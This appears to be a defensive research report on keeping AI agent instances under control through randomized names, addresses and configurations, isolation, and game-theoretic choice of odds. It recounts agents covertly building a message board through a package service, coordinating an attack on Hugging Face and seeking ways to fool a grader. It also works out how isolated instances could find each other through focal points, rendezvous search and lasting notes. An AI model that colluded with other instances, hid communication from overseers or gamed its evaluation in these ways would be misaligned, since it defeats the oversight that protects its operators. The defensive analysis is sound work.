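The company can stop more attacks with the same number of changes by staggering them. Suppose an attack requires the customer database's address, an account name and the export command, and the company changes each of them once an hour. If it changes all three on the hour, a ten-minute attack has an 83% chance of finishing before the next change. If it instead changes them in turn, one every 20 minutes, the chance falls to 50%. Evans and colleagues recommend staggering changes when an attacker has to overcome several defenses at once.

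How the company responds to wrong guesses matters even more. If each of the three details has 1,024 possibilities and the agent can test them only together, the combination has 30 bits of entropy and takes about 537 million guesses on average. If an error message reveals which detail is wrong, the agent can guess them one at a time, which takes about 1,500 guesses on average.

A defender can also change the environment in response to events rather than on a schedule. Evans and colleagues suggest re-randomizing after a crash or a suspicious request, but they caution that an attacker may find a way to probe without triggering the change. They favor combining scheduled and event-driven changes. Ahmed and colleagues note that a defender who responds to events doesn't have to recalculate the interval whenever hardware improves, but that frequent events can cause many unnecessary changes. An agent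 might trigger changes on purpose to disrupt other work.

The arithmetic suggests that a leaked address is a better reason to move the release server than a wrong guess. Moving the server after a wrong guess adds at most one bit of entropy, while moving it after a leak restores all the entropy that the leak removed, provided the agent cannot find the new address in the same place.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on active responses to AI attackers. In its experiments, an AI agent attacked practice networks, first without a defender and then with an AI defender that watched for intrusions and changed the systems in response. Without a defender, the attacker solved one small network in 77 minutes. On a simulated military network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none of them against the defender. On a simulated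 business network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%.

A smaller model defending the same business network detected the attacker ten times faster, but it did not replace the credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Early detection evidently achieves little without an effective response. The experiments do not show the effect of changing credentials alone, because the defenders also fixed weak settings and removed malicious software.

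The company could start by giving the release server a random name of eight letters and digits, which provides about 41 bits of entropy. The server would have to reject requests that do not use this name, because otherwise an agent could ignore the name and try all 1,024 numerical addresses. The company could choose a new name after each release, when no honest work depends on the old one, and whenever the current name appears in a log or a file that other instances can read.

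## Keeping separate agents from coordinating

The release server's new name stays secret only as long as no instance that learns it can tell the others. Instances that can communicate can also divide up an attack, or continue one that an earlier instance began. But they first have to find each other, and the company controls most of the places where they could make contact.

### The message board at OpenAI

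In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe how the agents found each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a hacking exercise to solve in its own sandbox. OpenAI intended them to work alone, but they all installed software from the same package service. Some noticed traces of other agents' activity there and found that they could leave messages using only their permission to install packages.

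About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the automated grader and for data at Hugging Face that might show how it worked. The figures are approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis.

The main board began with one agent's request for help on the evening of July 8. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on it. The next morning, an agent with the same exercise as the first and a much larger budget arrived. The first agent gave it its notes, and the newcomer organized hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group.

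METR concludes that the group reached milestones its members probably could not have reached alone. It also found duplicated work and open conflicts, and could not determine how much the coordination helped overall.

### What clearing the board achieved

OpenAI had already unintentionally erased an earlier board. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file, and the practice spread. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

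According to METR, the erasure happened on July 6, and the first of the new runs began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By 17:00 the next day, agents had set up a new board. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about that board started another, which became the main one. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents had previously left messages in files and now put them in folder names.

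The dates suggest that new agents reinvented the board, although Fortune attributes its return to the agents' persistence. Training may have made this easy, and rebuilding the service could not undo the effects of training. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It suspects that the behavior began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

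The rebuild removed the notes that agents had accumulated since May, so the new agents had to start over. But they set up a board in less than a day and filled it in only a few hours. At that pace, clearing the package service every night would leave the example company's instances only a few hours a day to cooperate, though instances that set up a board faster would have longer.

The incident provides little evidence about randomization, because OpenAI did not test it. After the rebuild, the agents again shared one service and saw the same list of entries, so a message that one agent put at the top appeared there for all of them. Testing randomization would have required giving each agent a different view.

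### Focal points

People who cannot communicate can often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. If both choose at random, they have a 1% chance of winning. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

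The agents at OpenAI started their messages with "zz". METR believes this was because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages first. The top of a list is a natural focal point. The agent that started the main board may have got the idea from an existing entry with a similar name, and later agents could copy the prefix.

Agents also came up with some ideas independently. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented the mailbox again, and this time the idea spread. Agents understood messages that seem too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests this is because similar models working on similar tasks share enough context to understand them.

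Aharon and colleagues measured how well language models coordinate without communicating. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One version of each question told the player to choose the same answer as a partner, and another just said to pick an answer. The table shows how often two answers matched, as a multiple of the rate for random choice.

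| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |

When the models were trying to match each other's answers, they did about as well as people or somewhat better. When they were just picking, people's answers matched little more often than chance, but the models' answers still matched about twice as often. The company's instances could therefore use the same folder for temporary files without intending to meet.

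Each column of model results combines different versions from one family, so identical copies would probably match even more often. Models from different families matched less often. A shared hint can also increase matching. When the researchers told the Qwen models to answer as people from Amsterdam, the models' score for matching a partner rose from 1.92 to 2.80. A company that gives all its instances the same instructions may accidentally be giving them such a hint.

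Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, found that isolated copies of some models could also convey a choice to each other in written text without prior agreement, and that this worked less well between models from different families. Using several families might therefore make coordination harder, but it would not be enough if the instances had a message board, since agents running two different OpenAI models used the same board in July.

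### Shuffling the list

Some of the models' focal points are easy to remove. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Choosing the first option works only if both players see the same order. More reasoning did not change this tendency, and one model often reasoned at length but still chose the first option.

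The company could exploit this by showing each instance the folders in a different order and under different names, so that "the first folder" would refer to a different folder for each instance.

But the places may still differ in other ways. When Aharon and colleagues told models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and shuffling did not affect this. Two instances could both choose the only empty folder, or the only one that other teams can write to, whatever its name. To remove these focal points, the company would have to make the places alike as well as rename them, which is hard with folders that people use for real work.

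### Meeting without common names

If the company succeeds, nothing distinguishes one place from another. In 1990, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied players in this position, who want to make the same choice repeatedly but have no common names for the options. At first they can only choose at random. Once they match, they have a precedent and can both repeat that choice. The company can remove that precedent by renaming the places between tasks, but it also has to consider how soon the first match will occur.

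Rendezvous search is the mathematical study of this question. *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026) traces one version to a puzzle Steve Alpern posed in 1976. Two people are in separate rooms, each with n telephones, and each telephone is connected to one in the other room. At each step, both people pick up a telephone and say hello. Each person has a private random numbering of the telephones, so agreeing to use "telephone 1" does not help.

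If both choose a telephone at random at every step, they have a 1/n chance of connecting each time and need n steps on average. If they can agree on roles in advance, one can stay with the same telephone while the other tries each one in turn, which takes (n + 1)/2 steps on average.

Two copies of a model with identical instructions may have no way to decide which should wait for the other. Bonamy, Pilipczuk and Sereni (2020), in *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph*, describe a strategy by Anderson and Weber that lets both follow the same rule. With n possible meeting places, each player divides time into blocks of n − 1 steps. In each block, the player stays in one place with probability of about 0.25 and otherwise visits the places in random order.

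When n is large, one player waits and the other tours in about 37% of blocks, and they are then almost certain to meet. Both wait in about 6% of blocks, and then they usually don't meet. Both tour in the remaining 57%, and they miss each other in about 37% of those blocks. On average, they take about 0.829n steps to meet.

Cembrano and colleagues found a slightly better strategy for four or more places. With four places, it shortens the average of about 2.57 steps by less than a thousandth of a step. For large n, the best known average is still 0.829n steps, and no strategy can average less than about 0.639n. To reduce the risk of a very long search, the players can use a strategy from *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem* (2016) that almost always succeeds within 4n steps when n is large.

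With 10,000 places to search, two instances using the Anderson-Weber strategy would need about 8,290 steps on average to meet. At 1,500 commands an hour, that would take about five and a half hours, and two instances with one-hour tasks would have about a 14% chance of meeting. But if they could write a program that checked 150 places a second, the average would fall to less than a minute.

### Places where agents can leave notes

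In the telephone puzzle, both players have to be in the right place at the same moment. Leaving notes removes that requirement and makes the search much shorter. *Fast Neighborhood Rendezvous* (2021) analyzes searchers who can write on a whiteboard at each place they visit. If they have fixed roles and can go directly from any of n places to any other, they are very likely to meet within a number of steps that grows roughly as √n × log n, which is far fewer than n when n is large.

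In a simple version, one instance leaves notes in 100 of the 10,000 places, and the other looks in 100 places at random. Each look has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so all 100 looks fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, and the second instance has a 63% chance of finding a note. With 200 notes and 200 looks, the chance is 98%. At 1,500 commands an hour, each instance needs only eight minutes to cover 200 places, and the second can start after the first has finished its task.

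| What two instances have in common | How they can find each other | How many tries each needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 writable places with the same names | Both go to the place that stands out | Perhaps only one |
| The same places under different names, where notes last | One leaves notes and the other looks for them | 200 for a 98% chance |
| The same places under different names, without notes | Each either waits or searches | About 8,290 on average |
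| No place that both can reach | They cannot meet this way | No number is enough |

Different names increase the work from about one try to 200, which may still take only minutes. Without lasting notes, the work increases another fortyfold, so the company can gain more by removing places where instances can leave notes than by renaming those places.

It may be hard to recognize all of these places. OpenAI provided its package service for installing software, not for exchanging messages. Any service can carry messages if one instance can change something that another can see, such as a list of recent requests.

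### Chance meetings among 200 instances

The calculations so far cover one particular pair of instances, but 200 instances form 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs. If each instance picks one of 10,000 places at random, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the same place, so on average about two pairs match.

To find the chance that at least one pair coincides, imagine the instances picking one after another. The second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/10,000, the third avoids both of them with probability 1 − 2/10,000, and so on. The chance that all 200 pick different places is

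(1 − 1/10,000)(1 − 2/10,000) … (1 − 199/10,000) = 13.5%.

At least one pair therefore coincides 86.5% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

| Instances | Pairs | Average number of coinciding pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 2 | 86.5% |
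| 1,200 | 719,400 | 72 | Nearly 100% |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of instances. To keep the chance of any coincidence below 1%, the company would need about 2 million places for its 200 instances. If the instances pick again for each one-hour task, the company would need about 48 million places to keep the chance below 1% over a whole day.

Long random names easily provide that many possibilities. With names of eight letters and digits, the chance that any two instances pick the same one is less than one in a hundred million. But this helps only if the instances have to guess the names. If they can list the 10,000 folders that exist, they only have to choose among those.

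The calculation also assumes that each instance is equally likely to choose any place. Suppose one place stands out slightly, so each instance goes there with a probability of 10% and otherwise chooses at random. On average, 20 instances then go to that place, and the number of pairs that meet rises from 2 to about 200. Removing a weak focal point can therefore prevent far more meetings than doubling the number of places.

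Two instances that meet by chance are still far from forming a group of 1,200. If 200 instances each choose a place at random, the expected number of groups of three that pick the same place is only 0.013. Two instances that meet also cannot easily direct a third to their place if the third knows it by another name.

Lasting notes remove this obstacle. If each of the 200 instances leaves one note and then looks in 100 places at random, it finds about two notes by others. In a random network with that many links, about 98% of the members belong to one connected group. Instances that replied to the notes they found, and returned to check their own, could therefore pass a message to nearly all the others. Each would need about 100 commands, or four minutes.

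### What a common signal is worth

Suppose two instances are trying to meet in one of ten places, and the company can monitor one place at a time. The instances succeed if they choose the same place and the company is not monitoring it. The company knows the method they use to choose, but not which place they will choose.

If the instances share a secret random signal, they can use it to choose the same place as each other every time. The company then catches them one time in ten, so they succeed 90% of the time.

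Agents that have no signal but use the same names for the places can't always use one place, because the company will monitor it. If they spread their choices over all ten, they will rarely meet. Their best plan is for each to choose at random between the same two places. They then meet half the time, and the company catches them in half of those cases by monitoring one of the two places, so they succeed 25% of the time. With three places, they would succeed only 22% of the time.

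Without a signal or common names, the instances choose the same place 10% of the time. The company is monitoring a different place in 90% of those cases, so the instances succeed 9% of the time overall.

The 25% plan is an example of a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept von Stengel and Koller introduced in 1997 (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, 2016). Several players with the same goal face one adversary. They can plan together in advance, but each must randomize independently. The team-maxmin equilibrium is the plan that gives them the best result they can guarantee whatever the adversary does. No other equilibrium of the game is better for the team, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023).

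Basilico and colleagues measure the benefit of a common signal by dividing the team's result with the signal by its result without it. They call this ratio the price of uncorrelation, and in the example it is 90/25 = 3.6. They prove that for a team of k members with m options each, the ratio never exceeds mᵏ⁻¹, and that some games reach this limit. With ten options each, the limit is 10 for two members and 100 for three.

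For 200 members the limit is extremely large, but the actual benefit may be zero. Basilico and colleagues also show that in some games the ratio is 1, so the team does equally well without a signal. For example, an instance that can copy the customer database by itself does not need to coordinate. Denying a common signal helps the company only against attacks that need several instances to make matching choices.

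It also matters whether a mismatch stops the team or just slows it down. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, studied teams that travel through a network while interceptors make some of the routes more expensive. In their example there are m separate routes, and the team pays for each route it uses, however many members take it. With a common signal, all k members take the same random route. Without one, they spread out over several, and the cost rises by a factor of

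m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ).

With ten routes and three members, this is 2.7, far below the general limit of 100. It never exceeds 10, however large the team is. The company would therefore gain more from denying a signal if it suspended an instance after a wrong choice than if it let the instance try again.

### Signals and messages

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes a signal that tells team members what to do from a channel that also lets them report what they know. The channel is at least as useful, because it lets the team do everything the signal allows. The board at OpenAI was such a channel. Agents used it to assign work and to share discoveries that others could not have made by following a prearranged plan.

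If two copies of a model both know the date, they could use it to choose a meeting place without exchanging a message. The company can monitor the likely meeting places more easily than it can remove every signal the copies share, because it also knows the date and has the same model. It can give test instances that date and the same list of places, tell them to meet a copy of themselves, and then monitor the places they choose most often. The test is less reliable if a misaligned model recognizes it and chooses differently.

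Agents on the board also could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents that published signing keys and 429 signed messages, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it. Confusion over identities may therefore hinder a group for a while, but capable agents can find a solution.

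The results on rendezvous and team games are mathematical and assume that the players already want to coordinate. The experiments by Aharon and colleagues used language models, but the models chose from short lists of everyday options. None of this work tested whether giving AI agents different names for the same places prevents them from organizing an attack.

### Separating the instances

In the example company, the package service is the most obvious place for the 200 instances to coordinate. The company could give each instance its own read-only copy of the packages it needs and a private temporary store, and delete the store after the task. An instance would then see no trace of the others and have nowhere to leave them a message, even if they all used the same names.

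OpenAI chose this kind of remedy after the incident. It is building more isolated sandboxes, adding network controls and requiring automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in more of its training and testing. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The measures it describes do not include randomizing names or addresses.

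Instances that have to work together, for example on the same repository, can't be completely separated, but the company can divide them into teams. Splitting 200 instances into ten teams of 20 reduces the number of pairs that can meet from 19,900 to 10 × 190 = 1,900. If each team has its own 10,000 places, the chance that at least one pair coincides falls from 86.5% to 17%. The company could get about the same reduction by having all 200 instances share 100,000 places, but a group that formed there could grow to 200 members, compared with at most 20 within a team.

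Randomization could then be a second barrier. Using different names for each team would make a leaked location less useful elsewhere, and renaming shared folders between projects would remove old meeting places. Shuffling a list causes little trouble if honest instances look up files by name, although it might confuse any that rely on the order.

The company also has to separate the instances everywhere else. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through its package service, but METR found that agents had also used other parts of the service. Some agents also exchanged files through outside websites. The company cannot rename or rearrange those sites, so it would have to block access or limit what its instances can send there.

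## Choosing the odds against an agent that adapts

Separating the instances stops them from pooling what they learn, but an instance working alone can still adapt to the company's habits. If the release server nearly always runs the same software, the instance can prepare an attack on that software. The company can choose the software at random, but the alternatives are rarely equally safe, so it has to decide how often to use each one. Game theory offers ways to set these odds, though its results here are proofs, calculations and computer simulations, not experiments on AI agents.

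### Two configurations

Suppose the release server can run configuration A or B, and an agent has to prepare its attack for one of them in advance. If the agent prepares for the configuration that the server runs, the company loses 10 on A or 4 on B. Otherwise, the attack fails and the company loses nothing.

B is safer, but if the company always runs B, the agent always prepares for B and the company loses 4 each time. Let p be the probability that the server runs A. The company's expected loss is 10p if the agent prepares for A and 4(1 − p) if it prepares for B. An agent that knows p and wants to do as much damage as possible picks the larger of the two. Raising p increases the first and reduces the second, so the company does best where they are equal:

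10p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 4/14 = 2/7.

The expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever attack the agent prepares. This is 29% less than the loss from always running B. Equal odds would be worse than always running B, because the agent would prepare for A and the expected loss would be 5. Game theorists call a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

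An agent that prepares either attack without seeing the configuration causes an average loss of 2.86, whatever its goals and however well it reasons. An agent that does nothing causes no loss. This makes the plan attractive against a model whose aims are unknown, but the company must estimate its own losses correctly. If the loss from a successful attack on A is actually 20, the same odds give an expected loss of 5.71 when the agent attacks A, and the company would have done better to stay with B.

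The company also has to know which attacks are possible. Suppose a third attack causes a loss of 3 on either configuration. Randomization then reduces the company's loss by at most 1 instead of 1.14, because the agent can use this attack whatever the odds. Any p between 25% and 30% achieves that reduction. If the third attack causes a loss of 4 or more, randomization doesn't reduce the loss at all. Hiding a flaw in code is an example of an attack that works whichever software the release server runs.

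### What the agent sees before it acts

An agent that can see the configuration doesn't have to guess. It can prepare both attacks and use the right one.

| Company's plan | Loss if the agent knows only the odds | Loss if the agent sees the configuration first |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 4 | 4 |
| A half the time | 5 | 7 |
| A with probability 2/7 | 2.86 | 5.71 |

The plan that works best against an uninformed agent is therefore worse than always running B when the agent is informed. If the agent sees the configuration a fraction s of the time, that plan's loss is 2.86(1 + s), which reaches 4, the loss from always running B, when s is 40%. Above 40%, no amount of randomization helps, and the company should run B every time.

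Many servers report their software version to anyone who connects, so s may be close to 100% unless the company turns this off. The company should estimate s before randomizing, for instance by asking a test instance to identify the configuration.

The loss is also 5.71 if the server reveals nothing but the agent can predict the draw, for example because it has read a script that chooses between A and B based on the date.

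### Paying to switch

The switching cost is what the company loses each time the configuration changes, for example through interrupted work. The company accepts this loss only because the agent learns about the configuration over time. Otherwise, the company could draw once, with the same odds, and keep the result forever.

Suppose the agent can always see from a log which configuration ran yesterday. If the company draws each day's configuration independently, knowing yesterday's doesn't help the agent predict today's. The server has to switch whenever two successive draws differ, which happens with probability 2 × 2/7 × 5/7 = 41%. If each switch adds a loss of c, the average daily loss is 2.86 + 0.41c. When c is above 2.8, this exceeds 4 and the company does better to run B permanently.

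It might seem that the company should respond to a higher switching cost by running A slightly less often. But when p is below 2/7, the total daily loss is

4(1 − p) + 2cp(1 − p).

This is a concave function of p, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. The company should run A either 2/7 of the time or never, and the best plan jumps from one to the other when c reaches 2.8.

The company could also draw less often. If the agent needs m days to discover the current configuration, the loss is 2.86 a day for the first m days and 5.71 a day after that. Over k days, the average is below 4, the loss from always running B, only if k is less than 5m/3. If the agent needs three days, the company has to keep each draw for fewer than five days. Its best choice is to draw every three days, just as the agent discovers the configuration, and randomization is then worthwhile as long as a switch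 costs less than 8.4. If the log shows yesterday's configuration, m is 1, and keeping each draw for even two days gives an average loss of 4.29, which is worse than always running B.

Real systems have more than two configurations, and switching costs vary among them. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2017) argues that a web application needs a good strategy for switching among its configurations. Its model weighs switching costs against the expected damage from several types of attacker, using public severity scores for known software flaws. These scores estimate how much damage a flaw could do, which helps in modeling the company's side of the game, but they are of little use for predicting what a misaligned model would try to achieve.

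Li and Zheng (2019) let both the switching cost and the time an attack takes depend on the configuration, so the defender has to plan the order of the configurations and the timing of the changes together. Prakash and Wellman (2015) simulated a contest over a group of servers under 72 sets of conditions. They found that deterring an attacker depended heavily on how well the defender could detect attacks, and that defenders with imperfect detection often had to make changes before they saw any sign of an attack. The simulated attackers could choose only among preprogrammed strategies, whereas a capable agent might invent others.

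### Committing to the odds

A company that randomizes for months cannot expect its odds to stay secret. It can plan for this by modeling the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which the company commits to its odds first and the agent responds, knowing the odds but not the result of each draw.

In the two-configuration game, revealing the odds does no harm, because an agent trying to maximize the company's loss can't raise the expected loss above 2.86. If the agent has a different goal, the company may even benefit from publicly committing to its odds. Suppose a successful attack is worth 2 to the agent on A and 4 on B, while the company still loses 10 on A and 4 on B.

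If the two sides choose at the same time, they are in equilibrium when the company runs A two-thirds of the time and the agent prepares for A with probability 2/7. Neither can then do better by changing only its own plan, and the company loses 2.86 on average. If the company instead commits in advance to running A slightly less than two-thirds of the time, the agent expects slightly less than 1.33 from preparing for A and slightly more from preparing for B, so it always prepares for B. The company runs B only about a third of the time, so its average loss falls to about 1.33.

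Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) gave a general method for finding the best commitment. For each possible attack, the method finds the odds that cost the company least among those that make that attack the agent's best option. The company then adopts the odds with the lowest cost overall. In the example, the agent prepares for A only if p is at least 2/3, which costs the company at least 6.67, and prepares for B if p is at most 2/3, which costs as little as 1.33. Finding the odds for each attack is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly even with many configurations.

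In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in two-player games, the side that commits to a strategy does at least as well as it would in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. They also find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, so a company facing several agents with different aims cannot rely on this guarantee, although it may benefit if the agents lack a common signal.

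Committing also depends on knowing how much each attack is worth to the agent. If the attack on A is worth 4 to the agent and the attack on B only 2, the agent responds to the same odds by preparing for A, and the company loses 6.67. The company would have to be more than 71% sure of the agent's preferences to choose this plan over the one that guarantees 2.86. It also has to assume that the agent reasons well enough to choose the attack that suits it best.

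Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) point out in *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* that earlier methods assume the defender knows all the payoffs and how likely each type of opponent is. Airport police may be able to estimate these from past smuggling cases, but a company has no comparable record for a misaligned model, and collecting one would mean letting the model attack. Until the company knows more, it should choose its odds based on its own losses, as in the plan that guarantees 2.86.

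### When to change addresses among decoys

In some games, the defender chooses when to change the configuration rather than which configuration to use. In *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, Clark, Sun and Poovendran consider a network with one real machine and many decoys. An outside attacker tries to find the real machine by measuring response times, since the decoys have less computing power and respond more slowly. The main simulation had 99 decoys, and the real machine took 100 milliseconds on average to respond. When the decoys took 120 milliseconds, the attacker needed about 14 seconds to classify each machine.

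The attacker can rule out the decoys one by one as long as the addresses stay the same. The network can undo this progress by giving every machine a new address at once, but this breaks all connections to the real machine. The researchers worked out when the change is worth making.

If the attacker scans r of the n machines each second, each second of delay raises the chance that it has scanned the real machine by r/n. Delay also reduces the number of connections to break, because users in the simulation opened one connection a second on average and closed 1.1. If the defender considers one broken connection as bad as an increase of β in the chance of discovery, waiting a second is as good on average as lowering that chance by 0.1β. The defender should therefore wait if r/n is less than 0.1β. With 100 machines and β set at 5 percentage points, it should wait if the attacker scans fewer than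 0.5 machines a second.

Against a slow attacker, the defender can wait until nobody is connected and change the addresses without disrupting anyone. A fast attacker may force the defender to act earlier, but adding decoys gives the defender more time. At the fastest scanning speed in the simulation, the attacker had a 10% chance of finding the real machine before the addresses changed when there were 1,000 machines, and a 1% chance when there were 10,000.

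This analysis takes the attacker's speed as given. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Cyber Defense*, a later paper by Clark, Sun and colleagues, lets the attacker see the defender's rule before choosing how fast to scan, which makes the interaction a Stackelberg game. They prove that the game has a single equilibrium, in which both sides follow threshold rules. In simulations, faster scanning steadily raised the attacker's chance of success up to a certain speed. Above that speed, the defender changed the addresses as soon as scanning began, and the chance fell to zero. The attacker therefore does best just below the threshold, which it can find by speeding up gradually until the addresses change.

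The example company can expect similar behavior from an agent that tries to avoid triggering a response. If the company watched each instance separately, 200 instances could each scan slowly enough to seem harmless. The company should instead add up decoy contacts across all instances and base its decision on the total.

The later paper also considers how realistic decoys should be. An attacker can expose a cheap decoy by testing whether it handles a network protocol correctly beyond the first few steps. With one set of costs, the best mixed strategy had about half the decoys imitate the whole protocol and the rest only its beginning.

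Both papers assume that the attacker is outside the network and knows nothing about which address is real, and that legitimate users receive the new address after each change. An instance with legitimate access to the real machine would receive the new address too. The rules could still be useful for machines an instance has no reason to contact. The equilibrium also depends on how much effort the attacker needs to scan, and an AI agent may need almost none.

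### Regular or random timing

In FlipIt, a game introduced by van Dijk and colleagues (2013), a defender and an attacker repeatedly take control of a resource, such as a password, from each other. Either can take control at any time, at a fixed cost per move. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, so the defender may not know that the attacker has control. Each side's payoff is the fraction of time it has control minus its average move cost per unit of time.

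Suppose the company replaces the release credential once an hour on average, and an agent wants a working copy for as much time as possible. Stealing the credential is worthwhile to the agent only if each theft gives it more than 36 minutes of control on average.

| When the company replaces the credential | What the agent can learn | Agent's best plan | Time the agent has a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
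| Exactly every hour | The interval, but not when it starts | Never steal it | 0% |
| Exactly every hour | The time of the last replacement | Steal it right after each replacement | Nearly 100% |
| At random, once an hour on average | The time of the last replacement | Steal it about every two hours | 43% |

In the first case, the agent steals the credential at a random point in the hour, so its copy works for 30 minutes on average. This is less than the 36 minutes the agent loses by stealing it. In the second case, the agent can time the theft so that the copy works for almost the full hour.

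In the third case, the company is equally likely to replace the credential at any moment, however long ago it last did so. A stolen copy works for an hour on average, whenever the agent takes it, so theft is worthwhile, but the agent cannot tell when its copy has stopped working. If it steals the credential every x hours, it has a working copy for a fraction (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x of the time. Given the cost of each theft, it does best when x is about 2.02.

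This matches the general pattern in van Dijk and colleagues' results. Moving at regular intervals is more efficient than random timing against an opponent that gets no information during the game. But an opponent that learns when the defender last moved can exploit regular moves completely, and random timing protects the defender against this.

Two of FlipIt's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The first is that an attacker cannot tell whether it still has control without attempting another theft. An agent usually can, by trying to use its copy of the credential. If checking took no effort and set off no alarm, the agent would steal the credential again after every replacement and have control nearly 100% of the time, even if the replacements were randomly timed. FlipIt also assumes that control is worth more the longer it lasts, but an agent that wants to publish a single release needs the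 credential only once. The company also cannot know whether a theft is worth 36 minutes or 36 seconds of control to a model with unknown aims, so it cannot calculate which interval would make the agent give up.

In FlipIt, takeovers do not get easier with repetition. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories developed PLADD, a model in which each takeover takes time but later ones are faster because the attacker remembers what worked. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications* describes PLADD as based on FlipIt. In PLADD, the defender can either take back control, which leaves the attacker's knowledge intact, or change the system so that the attacker has to start learning again.

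Suppose an agent needs ten hours to steal the release credential the first time and one hour for each later theft, and the company replaces the credential every 12 hours. If the company does nothing else, the agent has a working copy for 2 of the first 12 hours and then for 11 of every 12 (92% of the time). If the company also rearranges the environment with every replacement, the agent needs ten hours for each theft and has a working copy 17% of the time. If the company rearranges the environment only with every other replacement, the agent has a working copy 54% of the time.

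The Sandia researchers found that moving target defense is not always a cost-effective way to deter an attacker, and that the best plan can jump from not using it to using it as much as possible. In the two-configuration game, this jump happens when the switching cost passes 2.8. A company near such a point could choose the wrong extreme because of a small error in its estimates.

PLADD's distinction between taking back control and erasing knowledge is useful for agents, but only if the change erases what they know. An agent that has learned a general method for finding credentials, or has kept notes on one, might need only an hour to find them in a rearranged environment. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications* also objects that PLADD and similar models leave out the attacker's reconnaissance.

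### Agents that cannot remember their tests

In the games so far, the company hides part of the environment from the agent. It can also hide whether the agent's actions have any real effect. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyzes a company that tests a possibly misaligned model on simulated tasks before giving it a real one. The company erases the model's memory after each test, and every test looks exactly like the real task, so the model cannot tell whether its current task is real.

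In their game, a misaligned model gains R if it acts harmfully on the real task and loses 1 if it does the real task properly. It gets zero if it never receives the real task. The company runs N tests and gives the model the real task only if it behaves well in all of them. If the model always behaves well, it ends up doing something it dislikes. If it always acts harmfully, it never gets the real task. Its best plan is therefore to behave well with some probability p each time. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing every test times what it then expects from the real task:

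pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p].

This is highest when p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). The table shows the resulting chance that the misaligned model passes all its tests.

| Value of harm to the model (R) | 1 test | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.04% | Practically 0% |
| 9 | 45% | 13% | 0.001% |
| 99 | 50% | 35% | 14% |

More tests make the model less likely to pass, whatever the value of R. The company can therefore use this rule without knowing the model's goals, although it won't know how many tests are enough. Models that pass are also more likely to do the real task properly. With R = 99 and 100 tests, a misaligned model that passes does the real task properly 98% of the time, and its overall chance of passing and then causing harm is about 0.3%.

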